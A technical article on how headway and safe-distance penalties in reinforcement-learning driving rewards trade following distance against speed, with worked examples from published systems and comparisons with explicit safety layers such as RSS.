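# Time-headway and safe-distance penalties in learned driving decisions, compared with explicit safety layers

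## Time headway, gap and safe distance

A vehicle that follows another needs room to stop if the one in front brakes. A common measure of that room is time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed, in seconds. Some automated driving systems are built with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and learns to prefer the ones that earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each traffic situation. Designers often discourage tailgating by subtracting reward whenever headway or distance falls below a threshold. This headway penalty changes which actions the policy prefers, but every action stays available. The main alternative is a safety layer, a component outside the policy that can block, replace or modify an action before the vehicle carries it out.

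Whether a penalty alone can keep a vehicle above a minimum headway depends partly on the training method, which quantity the designer measures, and what "keep above" means. Researchers differ on the last two.

### The decision problem

The learned part of such a system makes fairly coarse choices. *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2018) describes a policy trained to drive a truck and semitrailer on a simulated three-lane highway. Once per second, the policy received 27 numbers: the speed of the ego vehicle (the one it controlled), whether a lane existed on either side, and the relative position, relative speed and lane of eight surrounding vehicles. It then picked one of six actions: hold speed, accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 or 9 m/s², or change lanes to the left or right.

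Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system developed at Ford in which a learned policy makes driving decisions and conventional feedback controllers operate the steering and pedals. The policy combines four speed choices with three lane choices, giving twelve actions. When it picks a lane change, the target position shifts sideways by one lane width and the steering controller follows it. They separate decisions from actuation because learning both together may take a great deal of training data. This split affects following distance, because a policy that decides once per second can take up to a second to respond to a braking vehicle ahead, unless a lower-level component responds sooner.

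Reward is a single number that the simulator returns after each step. Hoel and colleagues awarded up to 1 point per second for distance covered, subtracted 1 for each lane change, and subtracted 10 for a collision, leaving the road, or coming within one car length (4.8 m) of another vehicle.

The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

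Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Hoel and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 10 seconds ahead keeps about 90% of its weight and one 100 seconds ahead keeps about 37%.

The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. In the truck system, a neural network estimates a Q-value for each of the six actions, and the trained policy takes the action with the highest value. Any aversion to short gaps must therefore be reflected in these six values, each of which averages over the ways the traffic might develop.

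### Gap, headway and time to collision

The leader is the vehicle directly ahead of the ego vehicle in its lane. The gap is the distance from the leader's rear bumper to the ego vehicle's front bumper. "Headway", however, has two meanings. Green, in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, explains that highway engineers measure the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing a fixed point, because the inverse of that interval gives the traffic flow. Researchers who study drivers measure from the back of the leader to the front of the follower, because that is the room a driver has to react.

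Front-to-front headway and rear-to-front gap differ by the length of the lead vehicle. In Green's example, a driver at 96 km/h with a 1.0 s gap behind a 4.7 m car has a front-to-front headway of about 1.17 s. Behind an 18.3 m tractor-trailer, the difference is far larger. Loulizi, Bichiou and Rakha (2019), in *Steady-State Car-Following Time Gaps*, avoid the ambiguity by calling the rear-to-front measure "time gap" and the front-to-front measure "time headway". *A systematic review on close-following or short headways* (2019) found that over half of the articles it covered did not clearly define headway. SAE, the automotive engineering society, published *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023) largely to fix this kind of inconsistency. Stopping depends on the distance between the bumpers, so "time headway" here means the rear-to-front gap divided by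 the ego vehicle's speed.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the ego vehicle is catching up. It is the time until contact if both vehicles hold their present speed and path. Time to collision is infinite if the ego vehicle is not catching up.

Time headway and time to collision can differ greatly in how they rate the same situation. If the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a 40 m gap, its time headway is 40/30, or 1.33 s, regardless of the leader's speed. Time to collision is infinite if the leader also drives at 30 m/s, but 4 s if the leader drives at 20 m/s. A rule based on headway treats these two cases as identical, and a rule based on time to collision would not flag the first even if the gap were only 1 m.

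The learned driving systems do not all use the same measure. The near-collision penalty in the truck study depends on distance alone, and 4.8 m at 30 m/s is a headway of 0.16 s. Nageshrao and colleagues check that the gap, minus the relative speed multiplied by a minimum time to collision, exceeds a minimum gap. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the relative speed is zero, so the check requires only the minimum gap, however fast they are moving. The reference driver model in the truck study has a tuning parameter named "safe time headway", set to 1.6 s, which does not guarantee that the vehicle can stop in time. With the model's 2 m standstill distance added, the desired gap at 30 m/s behind a leader at the same speed is 50 m.

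### Safe distance

Safe distance is the gap that lets the following vehicle stop without hitting the leader if the leader brakes hard, under stated assumptions about reaction time and braking. Headway and time to collision do not account for braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a formula for safe distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from the company Mobileye.

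The formula comes from a simple worst case. The leader suddenly brakes. For a short response time the ego vehicle has not reacted and may even be speeding up. Then it brakes too, and both vehicles slow to a standstill. The smallest gap that avoids contact is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

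where

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear vehicle (here the ego vehicle) and $v_f$ is the speed of the front vehicle (the leader);
- $\rho$ is the response time;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the hardest the ego vehicle might accelerate during the response time;
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking it will apply afterwards;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking it assumes from the leader;
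- the brackets with a plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the leader's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the leader also moves forward while it brakes. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the derivation, so older copies may differ slightly.

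Suppose the ego vehicle and its leader both travel at 30 m/s, and the ego vehicle has a response time of 1 s. If they brake equally hard and the ego vehicle does not accelerate while reacting, their braking distances cancel, and the safe distance is the 30 m the ego vehicle covers before braking. If the ego vehicle instead accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle covers 31 m before braking and needs another 128 m to stop from 32 m/s. The leader stops in 56 m, so the safe distance is 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 m.

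| Assumptions (both vehicles at 30 m/s, 1 s response time) | Safe distance | As a time headway |
|---|---|---|
| Equal braking, no acceleration | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| Ego brakes at 4 m/s², leader at 8 m/s², no acceleration | 86 m | 2.9 s |
| The same braking, ego first accelerates at 2 m/s² | 103 m | 3.4 s |
| The same ego behaviour, leader stops instantly | 159 m | 5.3 s |

The same two vehicles at the same speed therefore need a gap of anywhere from 30 m to 159 m, depending on the assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulators should set the values. A large value for the leader's braking covers more of what real drivers might do, but it makes the vehicle extremely defensive. At the limit, shown in the last row, the vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

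The formula can also underestimate the safe distance. Its proof assumes that the ego vehicle brakes less hard than the leader, so that the gap keeps shrinking until both vehicles have stopped. If the ego vehicle instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4 m/s², the formula returns zero, but with a 1 s response time the gap shrinks by 4 m before it starts to grow again.

Human drivers mostly follow at much shorter distances than the longer ones in the table. Loulizi and colleagues analysed seven drivers during steady car-following on an airport access road near Washington, DC. At 108 km/h and above, the drivers' average rear-to-front headways ranged from 0.97 s to 1.86 s, and one driver's headway varied from 0.48 s to 2.99 s. The sample is small, but it suggests that a policy holding 103 m behind every leader would be unusual in ordinary traffic, and other drivers would probably keep moving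 into the space. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares its formula with the two-second rule that human drivers use. At 30 m/s, that rule gives 60 m, which is twice what the equal-braking case requires but much less than the unequal-braking case requires.

### A crash without a prior violation

A violation is a time step at which headway or distance is below the required minimum, whether or not a crash follows. A policy can have no violations before an emergency begins and still crash.

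Suppose the minimum headway is 1 s and the ego vehicle follows 40 m behind a leader, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle's headway is 1.33 s, comfortably above the minimum. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle holds its speed for the 1 s reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s², its maximum deceleration.

| Time since the leader braked | Ego speed | Leader speed | Gap | Time headway |
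|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 40 m | 1.33 s |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 22 m/s | 36 m | 1.20 s |
| 2 s | 26 m/s | 14 m/s | 26 m | 1.00 s |
| 3 s | 22 m/s | 6 m/s | 12 m | 0.55 s |
| 3.7 s | 19 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0 m | 0 s |

The vehicles collide after about 3.7 s at a closing speed of about 19 m/s. Headway does not drop below the 1 s minimum until two seconds in, when the ego vehicle has already been braking at its maximum for one second. A penalty or safety layer that acts only after this violation therefore could not prevent the crash. The two-second rule would not prevent it either, because with an initial gap of 60 m the ego vehicle still hits the stationary leader at about 14 m/s.

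If the ego vehicle could also brake at 8 m/s², it would stop with 10 m to spare, so the crash comes from the difference in braking. That difference matters more at higher speed. With these braking values and no acceleration, the headway needed to avoid contact behind a leader at the same speed is 1 s plus one sixteenth of a second for every metre per second of speed, which gives 1.9 s at 15 m/s and 2.9 s at 30 m/s. A fixed headway threshold that is just long enough at one speed is therefore too short at any higher speed.

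A vehicle can also violate a minimum headway without crashing. At 30 m/s, a vehicle 25 m behind a steady leader has a headway of about 0.83 s. It could drive this way for an hour without a crash while violating a 1 s minimum at every step. A low count of either violations or crashes is weak evidence about the other.

### What "kept above the minimum" can mean

Even after a designer has chosen a measure and a minimum, "kept above the minimum" can mean on average, with high probability, or at every step.

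*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways researchers write safety requirements, including a formal version of each reading. Let $N$ be the number of violations in an episode, one simulated drive of fixed length.

- On average: the expected number of violations stays below a limit, $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \xi$.
- With high probability: the chance of any violation during the whole episode stays below a limit, $\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \delta$.
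- At every step: violations have probability zero. With a minimum headway $T_{\min}$, gap $d_t$ and ego speed $v_t$, this means $T_{\min} v_t - d_t \le 0$ at every time $t$. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its safety requirement in this form.

Two policies can average the same number of violating steps per episode but have very different chances of committing any violation in an episode. For example, in episodes of 1,000 one-second steps, one policy might violate the limit for one step in every episode, while another tailgates for 100 steps in one episode out of 100 and commits no violations in the rest. Both average one violating step per episode, but the chance that an episode contains a violation is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second.

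The probability of any violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, because the count is at least one whenever a violation occurs. Holding the expected number to 0.01 therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of any violation. This limit is stricter than necessary, since it would reject the second policy above, which already meets the 1% target. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

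Many training methods discount violations in the same way as rewards, which can break even this link. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts as less than 0.007, so a policy could commit one at that step in every episode and stay under a discounted limit of 0.01.

"High probability" must also be defined over a time span. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is about 63%.

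The every-step reading is the strictest, and no vehicle can meet it unconditionally, because other drivers also control the gap. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, headway can fall below the minimum between one step and the next whatever the ego vehicle does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a car surrounded by traffic has no action that guarantees nobody will hit it, and that it can be sure of avoiding such situations only by staying off the road. Anyone who claims that a policy keeps its distance at every step must therefore specify how hard the leader may brake and how close another vehicle may cut in.

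## How a headway penalty is written and what it trades for speed

A headway penalty is usually one term in a sum. Other terms reward speed and discourage collisions or lane changes, and each has a weight:

$$r = w_v\,r_{\text{speed}} + w_h\,r_{\text{headway}} + w_c\,r_{\text{collision}} + \dots$$

Training maximises the total reward, so extra speed can make up for missing headway. How much speed offsets a given loss of headway depends on the weights and on the shape of the penalty. The policy loses a lot of reward with each metre where the penalty rises steeply as the gap shrinks, but gains almost nothing by leaving more room where the penalty is flat.

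### Penalties that start at a threshold

The simplest penalty is zero above a minimum and grows below it. Hou and Graf (2021), in *Decentralized Cooperative Lane Changing at Freeway Weaving Areas*, used one to train simulated vehicles on a stretch of freeway where joining traffic crosses leaving traffic:

$$h = \min\left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\min}},\; 0\right)$$

Here $t$ is the time headway and $t_{\min}$ is 1 s. The term is zero when the headway is 1 s or more and falls linearly to −1 at contact. Hou and Graf justify the flat part by arguing that more headway no longer lowers collision risk above some threshold. That may be true, but 1 s is too low a threshold at highway speed, as the braking example above shows.

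The weights are 0.1 for speed in m/s and 1 for headway, so driving 1 m/s faster offsets 0.1 s of missing headway. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 28 m/s, the leader drives at 26 m/s, and the headway starts at 1 s. The ego vehicle gains 0.2 per time step in speed reward by not slowing to the leader's speed. The accumulated headway penalty equals the accumulated gain only after about 5.6 s, when the headway is down to 0.6 s. This calculation ignores the other reward terms, but it shows that a policy can collect more reward by temporarily violating the headway threshold, even when the penalty starts at that threshold.

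A penalty can also be linear in the missing distance. Xu, Chen and Wang (2024), in *DRNet*, trained a policy to choose lane and speed changes on a simulated three-lane highway, with this distance term:

$$r_d = -\lambda_d\,|d - d_{\text{des}}|\cdot l_t$$

The distance to the vehicle in front is $d$, the desired distance is $d_{\text{des}}$, and $\lambda_d$ scales the penalty to at most 1. The factor $l_t$ is 1 during a lane change and 0 otherwise, so this term does not penalize a vehicle that stays in its lane, however closely it follows.

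Xu and colleagues describe a penalty for gaps shorter than desired, but their formula uses an absolute value, so it also penalises longer ones. If the desired distance is 15 m, gaps of 10 m and 20 m receive the same penalty. Writing $\max(d_{\text{des}} - d, 0)$ instead would match the description. The penalty grows at a constant rate as the gap moves away from the desired distance, and its maximum is low. Both it and the speed term scale to about 1 per time step, so one step of changing lanes at the worst possible gap is penalised about as much as one step at the worst possible speed. They vary $d_{\text{des}}$ to produce cautious or aggressive driving styles, and they rely on a separate action mask to exclude dangerous choices.

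Other designers base the threshold on time to collision. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) give a general form that applies a penalty whenever time to collision is below a critical value. The penalty can be a constant or the inverse of time to collision. The inverse equals the closing speed divided by the gap, so it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. They consider time to collision more suitable than headway because a small time to collision means the situation needs an immediate response, while a small headway may not. However, this kind of penalty does not penalize steady tailgating at the leader's speed.

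### A smooth penalty

Nageshrao and colleagues used a smooth curve in the Ford system. Their distance term is

$$r_x = \exp\left(-\frac{(d - d_{\text{safe}})^2}{10\,d_{\text{safe}}}\right) - 1 \quad \text{if } d < d_{\text{safe}}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the leader and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe distance. They penalise headways below 1.3 s and illustrate the curve with a safe distance of 40 m at 30 m/s.

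The slope of this curve is zero at the threshold, so the first few metres of violation add very little penalty. With a safe distance of 40 m, a gap of 38 m incurs a penalty of 0.01 per decision. The curve is steepest at a gap of about 26 m, where each metre closer adds about 0.04. It then flattens again, and closing the gap from 10 m to contact adds less than 0.1 in total. The incentive to leave more room is therefore weakest just below the threshold and near contact, where the danger is greatest.

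The table compares three of these penalties, unweighted, for an ego vehicle at 30 m/s. The last column is for a closing speed of 2 m/s and a penalty that starts at a time to collision of 4 s.

| Gap | Time headway | Linear below 1 s | Exponential below 40 m | Inverse time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.33 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 1.00 s | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 20 m | 0.67 s | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
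| 10 m | 0.33 s | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 5 m | 0.17 s | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 1 m | 0.03 s | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.00 |

Of the three penalties, only the inverse one becomes much steeper near contact, but in this example it has no effect until the gap shrinks to 8 m.

### Rewards fitted to human headways

Some car-following systems reward the headways that human drivers keep. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, describe two earlier examples. Zhu and colleagues (2020) encouraged the ego vehicle to hold a specific time headway taken from real traffic data. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used a log-normal probability curve whose parameters came from their data. A log-normal curve for headway $t$ has the form

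$$f(t) = \frac{1}{t\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the position and width of the peak. The reward is highest at the most common human headway and falls on both sides. With $\mu = \sigma = 0.4$, chosen here only for illustration, the peak is at about 1.3 s with a reward of 0.72. A headway of 0.5 s earns 0.05 and one of 3 s earns 0.07, so tailgating costs about as much as leaving a generous gap. Below about 0.3 s the curve is almost flat at zero.

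In these systems, headway measures efficiency, and time to collision usually measures safety. The headway term therefore penalizes the policy for leaving too much room as well as too little. It also passes human habits on to the policy, including short headways.

Kumar and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. Headway grows rapidly as speed approaches zero, so a car in a queue appears to be far behind its leader. At a gap of 2 m, the headway is 4 s at 0.5 m/s and 20 s at 0.1 m/s. The target headway is also the same at every speed. They replaced this fixed target with a desired distance that depends on speed. Their trained policies kept shorter distances than human drivers, which they report as a gain in efficiency without a loss of safety. They also used an action mask to prevent collisions, so the reward was not the only safeguard.

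### Rewards withheld at short distance

A designer can also stop paying for progress whenever the ego vehicle is too close. If the ego vehicle normally earns reward in proportion to its speed, the rule becomes

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\text{des}}} \ \text{ if } d \ge d_{\min}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The reward drops sharply at the minimum gap and is flat below it. A vehicle 1 m short of the minimum receives the same penalty as one about to hit the vehicle ahead, so widening the gap without reaching the minimum does not increase the immediate reward.

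This form removes the direct trade, since driving faster during a violation earns nothing. A policy might still accept a violation to gain more reward later. Suppose the desired speed is 30 m/s and the ego vehicle can either follow a leader at 28 m/s indefinitely or give up its reward for ten seconds while it closes in and overtakes. Overtaking loses it 9.3 points. Driving at 30 m/s instead of 28 m/s then earns an extra 0.067 per second, so it recovers the loss after 140 s, or later if the training method discounts future rewards.

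Withholding the reward during a headway violation discourages the violation only if the reward would otherwise be positive. Every term in the Ford reward is zero or negative, so setting the total to zero during a violation would cancel the other penalties and encourage tailgating.

*CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that corrects planned four-second trajectories, uses a related design. One training stage adds a bonus for progress, but only if the trajectory passes checks on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Because the checks cover time to collision but not headway, a trajectory that tailgates at a steady distance can still earn the bonus.

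### Which vehicles the penalty covers

Most of these terms depend only on the vehicle ahead. In the Ford reward, a car in the neighbouring lane has no effect on the distance term until it becomes the leader. DRNet's distance term applies during lane changes but also includes only the vehicle ahead.

The vehicle behind needs separate treatment because an ego vehicle that moves into a space 5 m ahead of another car may have a long headway itself while leaving the car behind with one that is too short. Li, in *Enhancing Intelligent Vehicle Lane-Change Strategies Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checks the distance to the vehicle behind at the end of each lane change and penalises an unsafe one. Hou and Graf penalise an attempted lane change that could cause a collision in the target lane, with five times the weight of their headway term. They also sum the headway term over all cooperating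 vehicles, which includes a follower that another vehicle has cut off. But they describe the rewards as local to each vehicle, in which case the penalty would fall on the follower.

### Ten seconds behind a slower leader

The Ford formulas can illustrate the exchange rate between headway and speed. The example below is a calculation from the published reward terms and does not describe how the trained Ford policy behaved. The speed term has the same shape as the distance term:

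$$r_v = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - v_{\text{des}})^2}{10}\right) - 1$$

In this example, the desired speed is 30 m/s, the safe distance is 40 m, the leader drives at 28 m/s, decisions are one second apart, and the weights are equal. The ego vehicle is 40 m behind the leader and waiting for space in the next lane. It can slow to 28 m/s and keep its distance, but it then loses 0.33 per second in speed reward. It can instead hold 30 m/s without losing any speed reward, closing in by 2 m every second and accumulating a distance penalty.

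| Time | Gap if closing in | Total distance penalty if closing in | Total speed penalty if slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 36 m | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 5 s | 30 m | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 8 s | 24 m | 1.67 | 2.64 |
| 10 s | 20 m | 2.85 | 3.30 |
| 12 s | 16 m | 4.32 | 3.96 |

After ten seconds the tailgating vehicle has a headway of only 0.67 s, about half the required minimum, but it has lost 2.85 points, while the vehicle that kept its distance has lost 3.30. Closing in loses fewer points if the next lane opens within about 11 s.

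Discounting widens the difference because the largest distance penalties come last, and Nageshrao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9. The total penalties over ten seconds, discounted to the start, are about 1.46 for closing in and 2.15 for slowing down.

A small violation pays even if the next lane never opens. With the same discount factor, slowing down at once and following at 40 m forever costs 3.30 in total. Closing in for two seconds and then following at 36 m forever costs 3.03. The ego vehicle delays the speed penalty by two seconds, and because the distance penalty is so flat near the threshold, it pays little for the permanent violation. (Both calculations treat the change of speed as instantaneous.)

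The example leaves out three parts of the Ford system:

- **The collision penalty.** A policy that risks a crash by closing in has to count this cost too, but the cost influences the choice only as far as the training traffic makes a crash likely.
- **The safety check.** This separate component would object to the ego vehicle's action at a gap of about 21 m in this example.
- **Adjustment of the desired speed.** Nageshrao and colleagues adapt the desired speed to the traffic. If it dropped to 28 m/s behind this leader, slowing down would cost nothing and closing in would cost 0.33 per second on top of the distance penalty, which reverses the result.

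The last omission matters most, so the calculation applies better to systems with a fixed desired speed. Abouelazm and colleagues say these systems are common and usually use the speed limit as the target.

### What a reward implies about crashes

The collision penalty should discourage risky trades of safety for speed, but it is often too small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 publications on learned driving, ten of them in detail. They developed eight sanity checks, several of which apply directly to headway and collision penalties.

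In one check, Knox and colleagues looked for reward shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide how a task is done rather than measure the outcome. They found it in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for keeping larger distances and penalties for getting close to other vehicles. They worry that a policy may collect the extra reward in ways that make its driving worse overall. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had this guarantee.

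Whether a headway penalty counts as reward shaping is debatable. If the only goal is to avoid crashes, the penalty is arguably shaping, because keeping a distance is a means to that end. If the law requires a minimum distance, the penalty measures whether the vehicle obeys the law, so it is arguably not shaping. Knox and colleagues reason similarly about a reward for driving in the right-hand lane, which may or may not be shaping depending on local law.

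Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, which people would readily prefer. Knox and colleagues could estimate total rewards for nine of the ten detailed cases, and in seven of them the crash earned more than staying parked. One of the seven was an urban driving reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), which subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. Standing still for ten seconds therefore loses as many points as a crash. The truck reward from the previous section has the same flaw, since a truck that crashes after a minute at full speed has earned about 60 points and lost 10.

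For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes the reward would tolerate. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive. They looked for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

They then converted $p$ into a distance. At this break-even point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful drives for every crash, and each crash happens halfway along the route, so for a route of length $L$:

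$$\text{distance per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

In their example, the reward is −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for a successful drive. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success is $p = 0.25$, or one success for every three crashes. If the route is 1 km long, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car covers more than 0.83 km per crash.

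The two real rewards were not much stricter. An intersection-crossing reward by Isele and colleagues (2018) had a break-even distance of 0.11 km per crash. The strictest of the nine, from LeTS-Drive by Cai and colleagues (2019), subtracts at least 500 points for a crash and more at higher speed, but its break-even distance was 1.02 km. That distance accounts for the speed term, although the printed total for a LeTS-Drive crash omits it. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with crash rates for US drivers and roughly estimated that a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would still meet the LeTS-Drive break-even distance.

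These results depend on assumptions about route length, speed and time limits, and Knox and colleagues ignored discounting. Different assumptions would probably not change the conclusion, however, because the gap between 1 km and realistic crash rates is so large. A policy trained with a reward that tolerates frequent crashes also may not crash that often, because crashing less usually still earns more reward.

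A reward that includes a term for keeping distance can still rank a crash above staying parked. One of the seven failing rewards, by Wang and colleagues (2020), gives 0.02 points for each metre of longitudinal distance to the nearest vehicle and 0.1 for each metre of lateral distance, up to a limit. Knox and colleagues calculated that a successful 1 km drive on an open road scores about 550 points, of which about 450 come from keeping a distance and 100 from reaching the goal. A crash subtracts 50 points. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores about 175 points, while a parked car loses about 3,700, mostly because it misses its target speed.

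Knox and colleagues also warn against tuning weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had done this, and Hou and Graf report choosing their weights the same way. A designer who adjusts weights until the policy looks good may be fitting them to one training method and one kind of traffic. The same weights can then produce different following distances with another method or in other traffic.

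### Experiments that vary a weight

A direct test of how much speed is traded for headway would vary only the weight of the headway penalty and measure following distance. Two experiments come close but vary different quantities.

Li tested penalties of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 for unnecessary lane changes, defined as those made when the gap ahead was more than 85 m, and kept a separate headway penalty fixed. Eight learning vehicles shared a simulated three-lane highway with ten others. Li gives the "time headway" thresholds as distances and the speed limits of 40, 60 and 80 in metres per second. The highest limit would be 288 km/h, so the speed units may be wrong.

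At speed limits of 40 and 60, the share of vehicles keeping a safe headway peaked at only 50%, with a lane-change penalty of 0.35. At a limit of 80, it peaked at 27.5%, with a penalty of 0.5. Li suggests that as the speed limit rises, vehicles earn more of their reward from speed and lane changes and less from avoiding headway penalties.

Some vehicles also avoided the headway penalty by overtaking instead of slowing down. A vehicle with nobody ahead cannot incur the penalty, and two of the eight often stayed at the front of their lanes. They got there by changing lanes often at limits of 40 and 80, and by driving faster at 60. One of them had an empty road ahead for 47% of the time at the lowest limit and for 86% to 90% at the higher ones. Knox and colleagues warn about this kind of side effect.

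Ma and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on CARE-Drive. They tested the system on 12,146 scenes from recorded real-world drives, scoring each planned trajectory from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. First they varied the weight of the progress bonus described above:

| Weight of progress bonus | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.738 |
| 0.5 | 88.749 |
| 1 | 88.840 |
| 2 | 88.720 |

The differences are tiny, and the highest weight scored slightly below no bonus at all.

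Then they added a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, at a single weight of 1. They applied it in one run to the part of the system that corrects position and in another to the part that corrects heading, the direction the vehicle points. The score fell from 88.837 to 88.682 in the first run and 88.655 in the second, but neither drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of scenes with less than full marks on collisions went from 204 to 208 in the first run and 201 in the second. The number with road departures rose from 497 to 502 and 522, respectively.

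Directly penalizing collisions and road departures did not reduce them overall, possibly because the original reward already discouraged both. Ma and colleagues also point out that these measures can jump when a trajectory changes slightly. The test is of limited use for questions about following distance because it tried only one penalty weight, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did. Neither CARE-Drive nor Li's study shows how increasing the headway weight affects headway.

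### Too much caution

Heavy penalties can also make a policy too cautious. Knox and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which a car learns not to move. Suppose a successful 1 km drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and the designer wants driving to be worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once in 100,000 km. Under the formula above, a crash must then earn about −1,000,000. Early in training, a policy might crash on one drive in ten, averaging about −100,000 per drive. Even at one crash in 10,000 drives, it averages about −90, so staying parked is still better. The policy may stop driving before it has gained the experience it needs to become safe.

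Knox and colleagues argue against keeping collision penalties low for this reason, because a penalty small enough for a policy early in training becomes too small as the policy improves. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision weight during training from a low value to its proper one.

Milder forms of excessive caution can slow traffic. Hou and Graf trained their policy with 1,200 vehicles per hour in each lane, where it outperformed simulated human drivers. At 900 vehicles per hour, its travel times were slightly longer than theirs and slightly fewer vehicles got through. Hou and Graf suggest that the policy learned to drive conservatively in congestion and kept doing so when it was unnecessary. Their reward combined several penalties, so the headway term may not be responsible. In Li's study, the highest lane-change penalty gave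 the highest average speed at speed limits of 40 and 80 but the lowest at 60. Li suggests that vehicles tended to avoid changing lanes at the 60 limit, which left some lanes crowded and others nearly empty.

With the Ford reward terms, a single headway weight can be too weak for small violations and too strong for larger ones. In the example with the slower leader, raising the weight from 1 to about 1.2 makes ten seconds of closing in score worse than slowing down. A two-second approach to 36 m still scores better than slowing down until the weight reaches about 13, because the headway penalty is so flat near the threshold. At that weight, any gap below about 34 m incurs a larger penalty per second than standing still on the highway, since the speed penalty never exceeds 1. If another car cut in 30 m ahead, the ego vehicle would have a strong incentive to brake hard. The speed term would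 do little to limit the braking, because its penalty is already 0.97 at 24 m/s and only 0.03 higher at a standstill.

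## Whether a penalty can be made large enough

In theory, a large enough penalty stops a policy from giving up too much headway for speed, provided that some policy can avoid violations altogether, every action has a predictable outcome, and training finds the policy with the highest possible return. In driving, no policy can avoid violations whenever another car cuts in, actions don't have predictable outcomes, and training doesn't find the highest-return policy.

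### When a finite penalty is enough

Suppose that every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that a violation subtracts a fixed penalty $P$. The ego vehicle has reached the last moment at which it can still avoid a violation. If it acts safely from now on, its return cannot fall below 0. If it takes the unsafe action, the violation follows $m$ steps later. Even with the maximum reward at every step, before and after the violation, the unsafe choice collects at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the discounted penalty removes $\gamma^m P$. The unsafe choice is therefore always worse if

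$$P > \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^m}$$

For other reward scales, multiply by the difference between the highest and lowest reward per step.

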